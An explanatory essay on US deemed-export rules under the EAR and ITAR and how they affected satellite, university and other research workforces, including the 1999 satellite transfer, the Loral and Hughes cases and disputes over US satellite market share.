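# What Deemed-Export Rules Did to Research Workforces in Satellites, Cryptography and Nuclear Science

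## What a deemed export is and whom it covers

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's country, so it requires a government license if shipping the same technology there would require one. An employer may therefore need a license before some of its scientists and engineers can work with that technology.

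Two sets of regulations contain a deemed-export rule. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the weapons, military equipment and related information on the US Munitions List. Both deemed-export rules are nationality rules, meaning they decide access by citizenship or immigration status.

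Satellite engineers, cryptographers and nuclear weapons scientists have all worked under nationality rules or similar restrictions, some for decades. The question of how such rules affect a research workforce arose again in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from accessing two of the company's AI models.

### The Commerce Department's rule

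The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the EAR, defines deemed exports in section 734.13. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* limits them to "technology" and source code. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so the drawings for a machine count but the finished machine does not. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. The definition excludes object code, the form that a computer runs. A foreign researcher may thus run a controlled program in an American laboratory without a deemed export, but reading its source code might require a license. Under a separate definition, exporting encryption software means sending it abroad or handing it to a foreign embassy or affiliate.

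The EAR do not apply to what anyone can find in a library or on a public website (encryption software is again a special case), or to the contents of patents or of courses in a university's catalog. For other information, an employer consults the Commerce Control List of items and technologies to work out which countries a license is needed for. Information that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is labeled EAR99 and seldom needs a license.

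Technology or source code is released when a foreign person's inspection of something reveals it, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. Stony Brook University's guide for its researchers, *Deemed Exports*, gives examples such as a technical document, a demonstration or a training session. Giving someone access to an instrument may release nothing, but teaching them to repair it may release technology. Anyone who uses a password or similar means to open controlled files, for themselves or someone else, needs the same authorization as an exporter.

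According to a law firm alert, Akin Gump's *Export Control Reform Offers Revisions to Key Terms* (2016), the State Department long held that a company violated the ITAR if it failed to keep foreign staff away from controlled data, even if none of them looked at it. The alert also notes that BIS took the opposite position for the EAR in June 2016. The State Department changed its position that September. *International Traffic in Arms* (2016), the final version of its new definitions, confirmed that theoretical or potential access is not a release. If a foreign employee does read the data, however, whoever gave the access is the exporter.

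A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green-card holder) or a "protected individual", an immigration-law term that includes refugees and people with asylum. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an older document that the bureau still posts, lists tourists, students, sailors, airline crew and diplomats among the people the rule covers. The reason it gives for the rule is that there is "no more effective way of disclosing sensitive technical information" than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor.

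BIS treats the release as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident or citizen of the United Kingdom counts as British for this purpose, even if they keep their Indian passport. When a person's status is uncertain, for example because of a possible link to a missile program, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country they are more strongly connected to. In 2007 an advisory committee proposed that officials also consider birthplace and earlier countries of residence, according to an Export Law Blog report from that year, but BIS has kept the test of most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

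An employer needs a license only if it intends to release controlled technology to the foreign person and sending that technology to the attributed country would require a license. Even then, one of the standing exceptions may apply. So an employer may be free to share a drawing with one foreign colleague but need months of paperwork to share it with another. The rules also consider whom the foreign person works for, as well as their nationality. BIS gives the example of an Indian engineer who once worked for an organization on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign bodies under special restrictions. An American company may hire that engineer under the ordinary rules for India. But if the engineer is on sabbatical from the organization, the company needs a license to release any technology subject to the EAR, because BIS treats the release as one to the organization.

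BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) allows one foreign person per license application, and the bureau returns applications that list several people without action. The employer sends the person's passport, visa and work authorization, along with a résumé that must explain every gap. BIS asks for all citizenships and permanent residencies, degrees, jobs, publications and military service with rank. It also asks for place of birth, which plays no part in deciding whether a license is necessary. Country alone triggers the license requirement, but BIS considers the person's history when deciding whether to grant the license. Its stated policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the applicant accepts the license conditions. These include a yearly report on the employee's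 visa and job until the employee obtains a green card.

Each application must also contain a technology control plan, which is the employer's written procedure for who may reach controlled technology and how it enforces the limits. BIS looks for six elements:

- management commitment to export compliance;
- a physical security plan;
- an information security plan;
- procedures for screening personnel;
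- training;
- self-evaluation.

In a laboratory, the plan usually consists of badge readers on certain doors, restricted folders on the server and a list of who may attend which meeting. Its main purpose is to keep the technology from people the license does not cover. A license for one Chinese engineer does not cover a second who shares the office, so the employer has to show how it will keep the technology from that person.

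### The stricter rule for arms

The ITAR have their own definition of export, which since 2016 has used the term "deemed export" for a release of technical data inside the United States. Technical data is the information needed to design, develop, produce, operate, repair, test or modify a defense article, which is an item on the Munitions List. It also includes software directly related to defense articles and classified information about them. A commenter on the State Department's draft definition asked the department to exempt object code, as Commerce does. The department refused in the interim version of its new definitions, *International Traffic in Arms* (2016), saying that the items left on the Munitions List were too sensitive. A foreign researcher may therefore run some programs under the EAR that they could not receive under the ITAR.

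The ITAR also cover defense services, which have no counterpart in the EAR's definition. The State Department's *Purpose and Definitions* defines a defense service as assistance to a foreign person, including training, in designing, building, testing, repairing or using a defense article. The definition applies wherever the assistance is given. Because it lists assistance separately from providing technical data, an engineer who advises a foreign colleague on a defense article may perform a defense service without showing that colleague any controlled documents. The definition covers both teaching and troubleshooting, which are much of what senior researchers do for junior ones.

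For individuals, the two systems differ most in which countries they attribute a release to. Under the ITAR, a release counts as an export to every country where the foreign person holds or has ever held citizenship, plus any country of current permanent residency, and the State Department's license must authorize all of them. When a commenter asked for the Commerce test instead, officials declined, saying that the ITAR were meant to have "higher walls around fewer, more sensitive items". In the September rule, the State Department confirmed that even a renounced citizenship counts.

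The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) used to treat birth in a foreign country as a possible sign of "loyalty and allegiance" to that country, and asked for more information if the United States barred arms exports there. In December 2007, DDTC stated in a formal notice that it considered country of birth a factor in determining nationality. Akin Gump described the practice as a significant source of conflict with foreign governments, companies and individuals. The 2016 rules ended it for deemed exports, and birthplace now matters only where birth conferred citizenship. A person who was born in Tehran to foreign parents and never acquired Iranian citizenship is not Iranian under the ITAR.

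### Nationality, clearance and need-to-know

A nationality rule sorts people by passport and visa. It is easy to apply, but an employer can't learn from it whether a particular foreigner or citizen can keep a secret.

A clearance is a government decision, made after investigating an individual, that the person may see classified information. Applicants must normally be citizens, and the decision then depends on factors such as their conduct, debts and foreign relatives. Need-to-know, or compartmentalization, limits people who already hold clearances to the information their own tasks require, however much the government trusts them.

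The nuclear cases mostly involve security clearances and need-to-know rules. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it. The State Department leaves transfers of Restricted Data to that act. Satellite and cryptography researchers, by contrast, mostly ran into export rules, and many of those affected had never handled a classified document. Evidence from nuclear laboratories about how secrecy affects research is therefore partly evidence about clearance and need-to-know rules, which makes it a weaker guide to the effects of a nationality rule.

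### The exclusion for fundamental research

The fundamental research exclusion exempts most university science from these rules. It comes from National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in September 1985 after several years of argument over whether open American science was helping the Soviet military. The directive made it national policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. Where national security required control, the government was to classify the work, so that researchers would know in advance whether it was restricted. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary work and industrial development. Both export regimes use nearly the same definition today.

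Technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish is not subject to the EAR, so a foreign student may help produce it and read all of it. The exclusion covers only the results of the research. If a sponsor supplies a controlled design for the work, the design stays controlled.

Researchers lose the exclusion by accepting restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. BIS allows some kinds of review before publication, such as a short delay to protect patent rights or a sponsor's check that the results do not reveal its confidential information. The exclusion is lost if the sponsor can veto the results. It is also lost when a company decides to keep a result to itself, and from then on the result is subject to the EAR if it is the sort of thing they cover. In one of BIS's examples, a government contract that keeps non-citizens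 out of the research is itself a "specific national security control", and work under it falls outside the exclusion until the researchers have satisfied the control and are free to publish. A university that signs such a clause for one project may therefore have to manage export licenses for knowledge that it could otherwise have shared with anyone. The results qualify for the exclusion again once the restrictions have expired.

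The ITAR version is narrower because it applies only to accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so a company cannot claim it even for work it means to publish. Under the EAR, a corporate laboratory that publishes its research freely can qualify. In practice the difference between universities and companies remains large under both regimes, because most companies keep at least some of their results private.

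### Four people in one laboratory

Suppose a private laboratory hires four engineers. The first is a naturalized US citizen who was born in China. The second is a Chinese citizen with a green card. The third is a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa, a temporary permit for skilled workers. The fourth was born an Iranian citizen, later became a Canadian citizen, holds both passports and is in the US on a temporary work visa. One of the laboratory's projects falls under the EAR and uses technology that needs a license for China and Iran but not for Canada. A second project falls under the ITAR, and a third is classified.

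| | EAR project | ITAR project | Classified project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalized citizen born in China | Full access | Full access | Eligible for a clearance after investigation, then only what the task requires |
| Chinese green-card holder | Full access | Full access | Not eligible for an ordinary clearance |
| Chinese engineer on an H-1B visa | License for China | Authorization for China, with denial likely | Not eligible |
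| Iranian-Canadian on a work visa | No license, counted as Canadian | Authorization for both Iran and Canada, with denial likely | Not eligible |

The two Chinese citizens may have the same family, education and opinions, but on the EAR project one can read everything, while the other, an H-1B engineer, cannot join a design discussion until BIS issues a license. The employer must consider the license requirement before the engineer arrives. According to New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*, a research organization's guidance to its own staff, an employer petitioning for certain work visas certifies on the form whether it will need a license to release controlled technology to the worker. If the engineer later gets a green card, the requirement no longer applies, under the ITAR as well as the EAR.

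If the Iranian-Canadian had acquired Iranian citizenship after Canadian citizenship, BIS would treat a release as an export to Iran rather than Canada. Giving up the Iranian passport would change nothing under either set of rules, because the EAR already treat a release to this person as an export to Canada and the ITAR would still count Iran. China and Iran are both on the State Department's list of proscribed countries, for which it presumes denial of license applications, so in practice the ITAR project is closed to both visa holders. American permanent residency would open it to either of them, whatever citizenships they had held before.

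The naturalized citizen passes both export regimes, because a former Chinese citizenship is irrelevant once the person is American, but might still be refused a security clearance. An investigator would ask about parents in Shanghai, property there and any remaining attachment to the Chinese state. The citizen must also follow the export rules when talking to colleagues. Explaining the EAR project to the H-1B engineer at a whiteboard without a license would be a deemed export by the citizen.

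### The ban on citizenship discrimination

Deemed-export rules do not give employers a right to hire only citizens. BIS has stated that the EAR "does not regulate employment matters", and that a company may employ any foreigner with the proper papers if it gets a license before releasing technology that needs one. A separate immigration statute, 8 U.S.C. § 1324b, forbids employers with four or more workers to discriminate by citizenship status when they recruit, hire or fire. It protects citizens, most green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum, but makes an exception for discrimination that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires.

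Export rules rarely trigger the exception because they borrow the statute's definition of a protected individual. The State Department (2024) defines a US person as a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual under section 1324b, and a foreign person as someone who is neither. An employer may therefore release technical data without a license to anyone the statute protects from citizenship discrimination. A job advertisement that reads "US citizens only, due to ITAR" misstates the ITAR and may well break the discrimination law. The two categories don't match exactly, because green-card holders who don't apply for citizenship in time can lose the statute's protection but remain US persons for export purposes.

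The H-1B engineer and the Iranian-Canadian are not in the protected group, so section 1324b does not stop an employer from rejecting them because of their immigration status. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 still protects them from national-origin discrimination, so a company that rejects engineers for being Chinese or Iranian takes a different legal risk from one that declines to apply for licenses.

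Employers have to comply with these laws using imperfect information. Under the ITAR they must account for citizenships a worker gave up long ago, but asking about nationality in a job interview can become evidence in a discrimination case. When companies asked in 2016 how far they had to inquire into past citizenships, the State Department repeated that all of them count and added that it would weigh each party's culpability after a violation. The maximum civil penalty had just risen to $1,094,010 per ITAR violation. The easiest way for an employer to protect itself is to over-comply, by excluding people or work that the law would have allowed. Section 1324b prohibits this when the people excluded are green-card holders or refugees, but largely allows it when they are engineers on visas.

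## Satellites after 1999: arms rules inside companies and universities

In March 1999 a new law moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control list to the State Department's Munitions List. The ITAR then applied to company design offices and university laboratories that had worked under lighter rules or none. Congress passed the law because of two rocket crashes in China and what American engineers did after them.

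### The crash reviews

In January 1995 a Chinese Long March 2E rocket failed while carrying the Apstar 2 satellite. Hughes Space and Communications had built the satellite for a Hong Kong operator, according to Satellite Today's *Export Missteps Spur Reforms* (2003). On February 15, 1996, a newer model, the Long March 3B, tipped over before clearing the launch tower and hit a hillside 22 seconds after liftoff. The crash destroyed a nearby village and the Intelsat 708 satellite, which Space Systems/Loral had built. Chinese officials reported six deaths, but other accounts put the number near 100.

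China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state company that sold the launches, traced the 1996 crash to a broken wire in the inertial measurement unit, the instrument that senses which way the rocket is pointing. Insurers wanted outsiders to check this finding before covering more Chinese launches. The company invited Wah Lim, a senior vice president of Loral, to chair an independent review. Lim recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and Daimler-Benz Aerospace, and several retired experts. They met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto and Beijing in April and May 1996.

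The reviewers objected that the broken wire did not explain all the flight data. They named two other places where the fault might lie and recommended tests. On May 10 a Loral engineer faxed their report to Beijing. Loral had no license for the review, and no government official had seen the report. A Defense Department export analyst found out a few days later from a trade newspaper. Around May 20 the Chinese team began testing one of the two alternatives, which it had rejected during the Beijing meetings and which turned out to be the cause.

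Officials in Washington disagreed about the harm. In June 1996 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that the report had disclosed no significant missile technology. That August, Defense Department analysts saw potential for moderate harm. By May 1997 the department's technology security office had called the review "a serious export control violation", because the engineers had performed a defense service without a license. A team from several agencies that reexamined the matter in 1998 was most concerned that Chinese engineers had seen how Western experts diagnose a failure and could use the same methods on missiles. Loral maintained that its staff had acted in good faith and that none of China's improvements to the rocket came from the review. Hughes denied that its employees had exported anything without authorization.

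The Cox Committee, a House select committee led by Representative Christopher Cox, agreed with the Defense Department. It reasoned that China's rocket and missile designers worked closely together, noting that the vice-director of a Beijing institute for control devices had attended both sets of meetings. It also judged that China could adapt the Long March 3B's guidance system for a road-mobile intercontinental missile. The evidence that the reviewers helped China find the fault is fairly strong, since they suggested a cause that the Chinese team had already ruled out. The evidence that Chinese missiles benefited is weaker, because the official assessments only predicted that the missiles could become more reliable, or were likely to.

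In January 2002 Loral settled for $20 million, the largest penalty an American company had paid under the Arms Export Control Act, according to USINFO's *Customs Service Probe Hits Loral With $20 Million Fine* (2002). About $6 million of it was for improving the company's own export controls. Loral neither admitted nor denied the charges, and the Justice Department closed its investigation, according to the company's announcement in SpaceNews' *Justice Department Declines Further Action*. In March 2003 Hughes and Boeing agreed to a $32 million penalty over both crashes. Boeing was a party because it had bought the Hughes satellite business in 2000, SpaceDaily (2003) reported. The two companies owed $20 million in cash, and the rest counted as spending on compliance.

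### Congress's case and the 1999 law

Congress passed *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999*, the annual defense authorization act, before the Cox Committee had finished its report, and President Clinton signed it on October 17, 1998. The act's satellite provisions begin with Congress's view that American business interests "must not be placed above United States national security interests". Congress also said that satellites should be under the same controls as munitions because their technology was militarily sensitive, and that the United States should not export missile equipment or technology to China that would improve Chinese missiles or space launchers.

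Section 1514 targeted the stages of a satellite launch at which Congress thought know-how was escaping. A satellite's builders have to give the rocket's builders measurements, join the two machines and test them together, and if the launch fails, both sides want to know why. The section required Defense Department monitors at all these stages, at the company's expense. It also required a State Department license to take part in any crash investigation. Launches in NATO countries and by other major allies were exempt.

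Section 1513 transferred "all satellites and related items," including satellite fuel, test equipment and replacement parts, to the Munitions List on March 15, 1999. It also took away the president's power to move them back. Presidents normally decide which list an item belongs on, and they can ease the controls once a technology becomes common. According to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), space-related items were the only items with civilian uses that the law required the government to treat as defense articles. The State Department (2014) narrowed the satellite category in May 2014, after Congress had returned the power to the president.

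The law poorly matched the conduct that prompted it. Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* noted that the Loral and Hughes incident came before the Clinton administration moved commercial satellites to Commerce. According to The Space Review, Clinton ordered that move in March 1996 and it was complete by October. Loral's licenses for launching Intelsat 708 had come from the State Department, and neither allowed a failure investigation. The 1995 crash better supports Congress's decision. *The Global Impact of ITAR on the For-Profit and Non-Profit Space Communities* (Dwyer, Gettliffe and colleagues, 2012) reports that Commerce reviewed the analysis of that failure and allowed its transfer to China.

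The ITAR had long required a license for failure investigations, as the State Department noted when it published the new rules. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Oversight of Satellite Export Controls* (2001) records a June 2000 hearing at which Clayton Mowry, executive director of the Satellite Industry Association, called the law "a very blunt instrument." Mowry said the problem had been launches in China and the reviews that followed, but Congress had responded by restricting satellite exports to the entire world. The charges against the companies concerned advice that their experts gave to a Chinese state enterprise, but the remedy also restricted whom American companies and universities could let work on a satellite.

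### A foreign engineer at a satellite company

The State Department's *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1999) put the law into effect. They placed all spacecraft on the Munitions List, including scientific and research satellites, along with all parts specially designed or modified for them. Only the International Space Station stayed under Commerce Department control. Technical data now included everything a launch company needs to know about a satellite, such as its mass, its electrical connections and how it fits onto the rocket.

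Suppose a French engineer on a work visa designs antennas for an American maker of communications satellites. Before March 1999, the company could probably have shown this engineer many of its drawings without a license. John Holum, the State Department's senior adviser for arms control, told a Senate hearing that many satellite parts and the data about them now required a license for the first time in several years. After the change, each controlled drawing was technical data about a defense article, and showing it to the engineer was an export to France.

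The company therefore needed a license and a technology control plan. Abbey and Lane (2009), in *United States Space Policy*, also list changes to buildings and computer networks, and staff to escort and monitor the foreign employee. A license covers particular technology, so if this one covered antennas but not propulsion, the engineer would have to leave a design meeting when discussion turned to the thrusters.

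American colleagues had to be careful about what they said, because helping a foreign person with a satellite was now a defense service. To provide one, a company needs a technical assistance agreement, a contract with the foreign party that the State Department approves and that sets out what help the company may give. The 1999 rule required such an agreement even when the American engineer relied only on public information. According to Dwyer and colleagues, companies needed one before any technical conversation with a foreign customer, including about a bid. For launches in countries such as China or Russia, the company also had to give the Defense Department advance notice of every meeting with the foreign launch provider.

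Holum defended the department's speed. In the first six months, applications that several agencies had to review took an average of 70 working days, and over the next eight months the average fell to 50. The State Department decided simpler applications alone in 17 or 18 days. All these times were well within its 90-day target and shorter than the industry had predicted. Even so, 50 working days is ten weeks, a long time to wait for permission to answer a question raised in a design meeting.

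In July 2000 the department introduced four-year bulk licenses for satellite parts and data going to approved firms in allied countries. Mowry said licensing staff at several large contractors expected the licenses to remove roughly 70 percent of their application problems. But the licenses were designed for repeated shipments to foreign companies and did little for a company that wanted to hire a foreign engineer.

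### A foreign student in a space laboratory

Universities had expected the fundamental research exclusion to protect them. Suppose an Indian doctoral student is building a particle detector for a NASA science satellite, and the laboratory will publish everything it learns. The published findings are exempt from the ITAR, but the detector's status is less clear. *Summary of ITAR Dilemma* (2001), by the Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research universities, reports that at least one federal agency held that the exclusion covered written results. A detector is hardware, and hardware that flies on a satellite is part of a spacecraft system, which the Munitions List covers.

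The student also needs information from the company that makes the satellite, such as where to put the bolt holes, which connectors to use and how large the detector may be. According to COGR, contractors and funding agencies were insisting on an export license before an American researcher passed such details to a foreign student. The student would still be free to publish the detector's measurements.

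COGR considered this a misreading of the law. It argued that President Reagan's 1985 directive protected the conduct of fundamental research as well as its results, and that Congress had transferred only the satellites on Commerce's list, which had not named scientific satellites. In the law journal article *Space-Based Fundamental Research and the ITAR*, Claus argued that the rules were so vague and broad that they restricted protected speech.

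Three university associations, together representing most of the major research universities affected by the ITAR, sent the Senate hearing a list of cases. COGR expanded the list the following February in its *Examples of University Problems* (2001). One case involved Gravity Probe B, a Stanford-led satellite experiment to test Einstein's theory of gravity. A Chinese postdoctoral researcher had written software for the experiment and sent it to NASA for review. NASA stamped the software and its report "ITAR-controlled" and insisted that the researcher needed a license to read its comments on the work.

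In another case, a Turkish graduate student had invented a rocket fuel that the university was patenting. A company wanted to pay for more tests but insisted that it would need a license to share its information with the student. A defense contractor told a university to take a Canadian off a project testing devices for growing cells in space, although the contract did not restrict foreign staff. The contractor may have been applying the wrong regulation, because the devices were for the International Space Station, which the State Department had left under Commerce Department control.

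The rules also affected American researchers. On one NASA project, a European university was falling behind with an instrument, and each month of delay would cost NASA $1 million. The American scientist who could have helped did not travel, because the university could not promise that the trip was legal without a license. One doctoral student built a small satellite from parts bought at an electronics store and published the design online. A university in Moscow offered to launch it for free, but the student's university concluded that the ITAR did not seem to permit this. A private launch would have cost the student's university at least $500,000.

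Universities chose these cases to support their demand that the rules change, and most of the people and institutions in them are anonymous. The cases are good evidence of the kinds of problem that arose, but not of how common each kind was. Thomas Zurbuchen's case is easier to check. He was a Swiss citizen at the University of Michigan, leading work on an instrument for MESSENGER, NASA's Mercury probe, when satellites moved to the Munitions List in 1999. Dwyer and colleagues report that the change cut him off from his own project until he got a green card. His laboratory later became a US-only workplace with locked doors and computers.

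Some universities, including Michigan, set up restricted laboratories and accepted controlled work. MIT and the University of Maryland kept their campuses open to all nationalities and turned down contracts that would have restricted access. Dwyer and colleagues cite an earlier study by Broniatowski and colleagues, which found that MIT had refused more than $3 million in research contracts over two years because of clauses restricting publication or nationality. Berkeley had refused half a million dollars from the Army Corps of Engineers.

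Each university spent more than $400 million a year on research, so the refusals came to less than 1 percent of that spending. Dwyer and colleagues object that this understates the loss. Most of the refused contracts were in engineering and computer science, so departments such as aerospace engineering lost a larger share of their funding. The figures also leave out contracts that researchers never applied for.

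### The 2002 exemption and its gaps

The State Department responded to the universities on March 29, 2002, after months of talks with NASA, the Defense Department and the White House science office. AIP's *State Department Issues ITAR Amendment* (2002), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, reprinted the main passages. Accredited American universities could now send research satellites and instruments to certain foreign institutions without a license, and could help their foreign partners put them together. The exemption had several conditions:

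- the university had made the item only for fundamental research, and all information about it would be published;
- the foreign partner was a university or a government or government-funded research center in a NATO country, another major US ally, or a member state of the European Union or the European Space Agency;
- everyone involved on the foreign side was a national of one of these countries.

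The exemption also covered nationals of those countries inside the United States, so a Swedish or Japanese student could benefit from it, but the Indian student would not, nor would a Chinese or Russian one. If the Swedish partner had a Chinese researcher on its team, the whole exchange could lose the exemption.

Other limits on the exemption applied regardless of nationality. It did not cover joining a satellite to its rocket, or items under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among governments to limit the spread of missiles. It also gave no access to technical data that the ITAR otherwise controlled, so a foreign student still needed a license to see a satellite maker's controlled drawings, even to check the position of bolt holes. Private companies could not use the exemption or the ITAR's research exclusion, although they built many of the satellites that carried university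 instruments.

University associations had asked for more than this. They wanted the ITAR's research exclusion to work like the EAR's, and ideally wanted scientific satellites to return to Commerce Department control. In 2004 universities had to defend the EAR exclusion too, when the department's inspector general recommended tighter limits on foreign nationals' access to technology with military uses. Provosts from twelve universities, led by MIT, wrote to object.

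### The 2007 workshop and over-compliance

Five years after the exemption, NASA's science chief, Mary Cleave, was still hearing complaints from space researchers. She asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to bring the parties together. More than 60 people met in Washington in September 2007, including university scientists, company and laboratory export officers, and officials from the State Department, NASA and Commerce. Finarelli and Alexander (2008) summarized the discussion without claiming a consensus.

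They report that it was still unclear whether the 2002 exemption had brought universities substantial relief. Participants did not know whether research counted as fundamental when its results were intended for publication, or only once they had been published. They were also unsure what they could tell a foreign student or team member without a license. Many projects combined a university with a company or a federal laboratory, and the rules were different for each. Contractors and federal laboratories working on science satellites needed a license or an agreement even to discuss mission plans with a foreign colleague, and the paperwork added cost and delay.

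The uncertainty also led to over-compliance. Finarelli and Alexander write that institutions read the regulations conservatively to stay out of legal trouble, and so often took on "burdens that might not be necessary". Fines on the institution were only one reason. Dwyer and colleagues note that academics could be personally liable for violations. The State Department did not penalize anyone for leaving out a foreign student who could lawfully have taken part. Checking whether a project was controlled also took time, and universities on short research grants often found it quicker to treat it as controlled.

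The Loral case had also shown how hard it was to tell what was allowed. Before the reviewers met the Chinese engineers, a Loral manager told them that they had no license but could ask questions and discuss anything in the public domain. According to the State Department, this advice was wrong. Giving a foreigner an encyclopedia article does not require a license, but an experienced engineer who provides the same article during a technical discussion may be performing a defense service, because the choice of article conveys expertise. Under that test, a professor cannot tell whether a conversation is legal by checking whether the facts in it are public. Dwyer and colleagues report that some aerospace engineering professors limited what they said in lectures for fear of releasing controlled information to foreign students.

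Over-compliance also spread through contracts. A satellite maker that was unsure of the rules could write a ban on foreign staff into its contract with a university, which then had to accept the ban, negotiate or give up the money. COGR complained that some NASA staff believed it was their job to enforce the regulations but were unsure what the regulations required. It also described closed scientific meetings where, according to attendees, speakers discussed nothing their foreign colleagues did not already know.

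The law probably required some exclusions. Zurbuchen was Swiss, Switzerland is not in NATO, and the university exemption did not yet exist in 1999. The exclusion of the Canadian on the space station project looks more like over-compliance. Both lost access to their work, and neither could easily have found out whether the law or an institution's caution was responsible.

### Effects that nobody counted

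Nobody appears to have published a count of the foreign researchers whom satellite companies or university laboratories turned away, or of students who chose another field because of the rules. The most direct claims come without figures. Abbey and Lane cite a 2007 report in the trade magazine *Aviation Week* that companies were starting to phase out hiring foreign nationals. Dwyer and colleagues write that American aerospace programs had far fewer foreign students than other fields, which they attribute to restricted access to university projects and the difficulty of finding a job in the industry afterwards.

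That explanation is plausible, but aerospace might have had few foreign students even without the 1999 law. Military contractors already preferred citizens for many jobs because classified work requires a clearance, and this would have discouraged foreign students. Security checks on student visas also became stricter after the September 2001 attacks. Separating these causes would require enrollment data by citizenship for aerospace and a similar field, such as mechanical engineering, for several years before and after 1999. Comparing schools that accepted restricted projects with those that refused them would also help.

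Money and paperwork are better documented. A 2007 government survey put the space industry's compliance costs at about $49 million a year. The State Department told the Senate that it had considered more than 2,000 satellite license applications in about fifteen months. Frederick Tarantino, president of the Universities Space Research Association, wrote in *ITAR Harms Science* that all 102 of its member universities voted in 2008 for reform of the ITAR. The vote shows that the complaint was widespread, but it doesn't measure how many people the rules had kept out.

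Licensing records would not show this either, because an employer that decides not to interview foreign engineers never applies for a license. Zurbuchen's case is known partly because he stayed in the field, and he later ran NASA's science programs. A student who read that a laboratory accepted only US persons and then chose another subject or country would not appear in any of these records.

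## How much of the satellite industry's decline the rules explain

The most common criticism of the 1999 law is that it made the United States lose its lead in building satellites. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market* repeats this criticism, saying that the law limited American companies' sales abroad and encouraged foreign rivals to gain market share. Critics usually cite a fall in U.S. market share from 83 percent to about 50 percent and losses of up to $6 billion. Sales are better documented than hiring, so the satellite market offers a chance to measure the rules' effect on an industry.

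### Competing counts

Both numbers appear in The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*, an essay from January 2006. It gives the average American share of commercial satellite manufacturing as 83 percent before the 1999 change and 50 percent by the time of writing. It doesn't give the first year of the earlier period, and it warns that export rules were only one cause of the decline. New Space Economy's *The ITAR Trap*, an article on a space business website, repeats the figures but dates the fall "by 2008" and credits The Economist.

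The $6 billion is the top of a range that starts at $2.5 billion. An essay in The Space Review counted at least six satellites that Chinese operators had ordered from European and Israeli builders since 1999, worth $1.5 billion to $3 billion. From conversations with executives, it estimated that American companies had also not bid on three to six contracts in other countries because they expected trouble with the ITAR. The top figure is about twelve lost satellites at $500 million each, the highest price the essay gives for a typical large communications satellite. Reaching it also requires assuming that American companies would have won every order.

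The government's count is in *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which the Air Force Research Laboratory carried out with the Commerce Department. The study compared the years before 1999 with 2002 to 2006 and treated the years between as a transition, because satellites take years to build. *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues, 2008) used a launch database the team had compiled for the Pentagon at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center.

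| Source | What was counted | American share before | American share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Review | Commercial communications satellites | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (by 2006) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Revenue from all satellites, including government ones | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | All commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) |
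| Air Force Research Laboratory | Commercial communications satellites launched to geosynchronous orbit | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) |
| Van Atta and colleagues | Revenue from commercial geosynchronous satellites | 68% (1995–99) | 58% (2000–06) |

Geosynchronous satellites, which circle the Earth once a day and so stay over the same region, are the best test of an export rule because they make up most of the export market. On both counts, the American share of them fell by 10 points rather than 33. Much of the difference comes from Iridium and Globalstar, fleets of small low-orbit satellites launched in the late 1990s. American companies built most of the satellites in such fleets, so the American share would have dropped once the fleets were complete, whatever the export rules.

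### Orders that came before the law

A satellite counts as revenue in the year it launches, 20 to 30 months after the order, so almost every satellite launched before late 2000 was ordered before the rules changed in March 1999. Yet the Air Force Research Laboratory found that the American share of revenue had already dropped from 63 to 52 percent in 1999–2001, about half of the total decline, and the geosynchronous share had dropped from 72 to 66 percent. Some customers may have reacted when Congress passed the law in October 1998, but the rules can't explain decisions made in 1997.

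The earlier period is not a clean baseline either, because the State Department still licensed commercial communications satellites in 1994 and 1995. American companies therefore sold many of the satellites launched before 1999 under State Department licensing, and they still won most of the market. The 1999 regime was stricter, with Defense Department monitors and longer waits, but the return to the State Department alone was not enough to drive customers away.

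The same delay also weakens the opposing conclusion, by Van Atta and colleagues, that there was "little quantitative evidence" that export controls had hurt the main American satellite builders abroad. They counted satellites launched in 2000 and 2001 as products of the stricter regime, although they estimated elsewhere that the change first affected satellites launched in 2002. Mixing unaffected satellites with affected ones would hide part of any effect. They also had no price for more than a third of the European satellites and assumed $200 million for each geosynchronous one.

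### Rival explanations

The telecommunications boom ended soon after the rules changed. Van Atta and colleagues report that satellite operators were using only about 60 percent of their capacity, and that an average new satellite could do about nine times the work of one launched in 1990. Forecast International, a market research firm, also said in Satellite Today's *Study* (2007) that satellites had become so large and long-lived that operators needed fewer of them. A slump shrinks every builder's sales, but it lowers the American share only if American builders depended more on the customers who stopped buying, and they did depend heavily on the low-orbit fleets.

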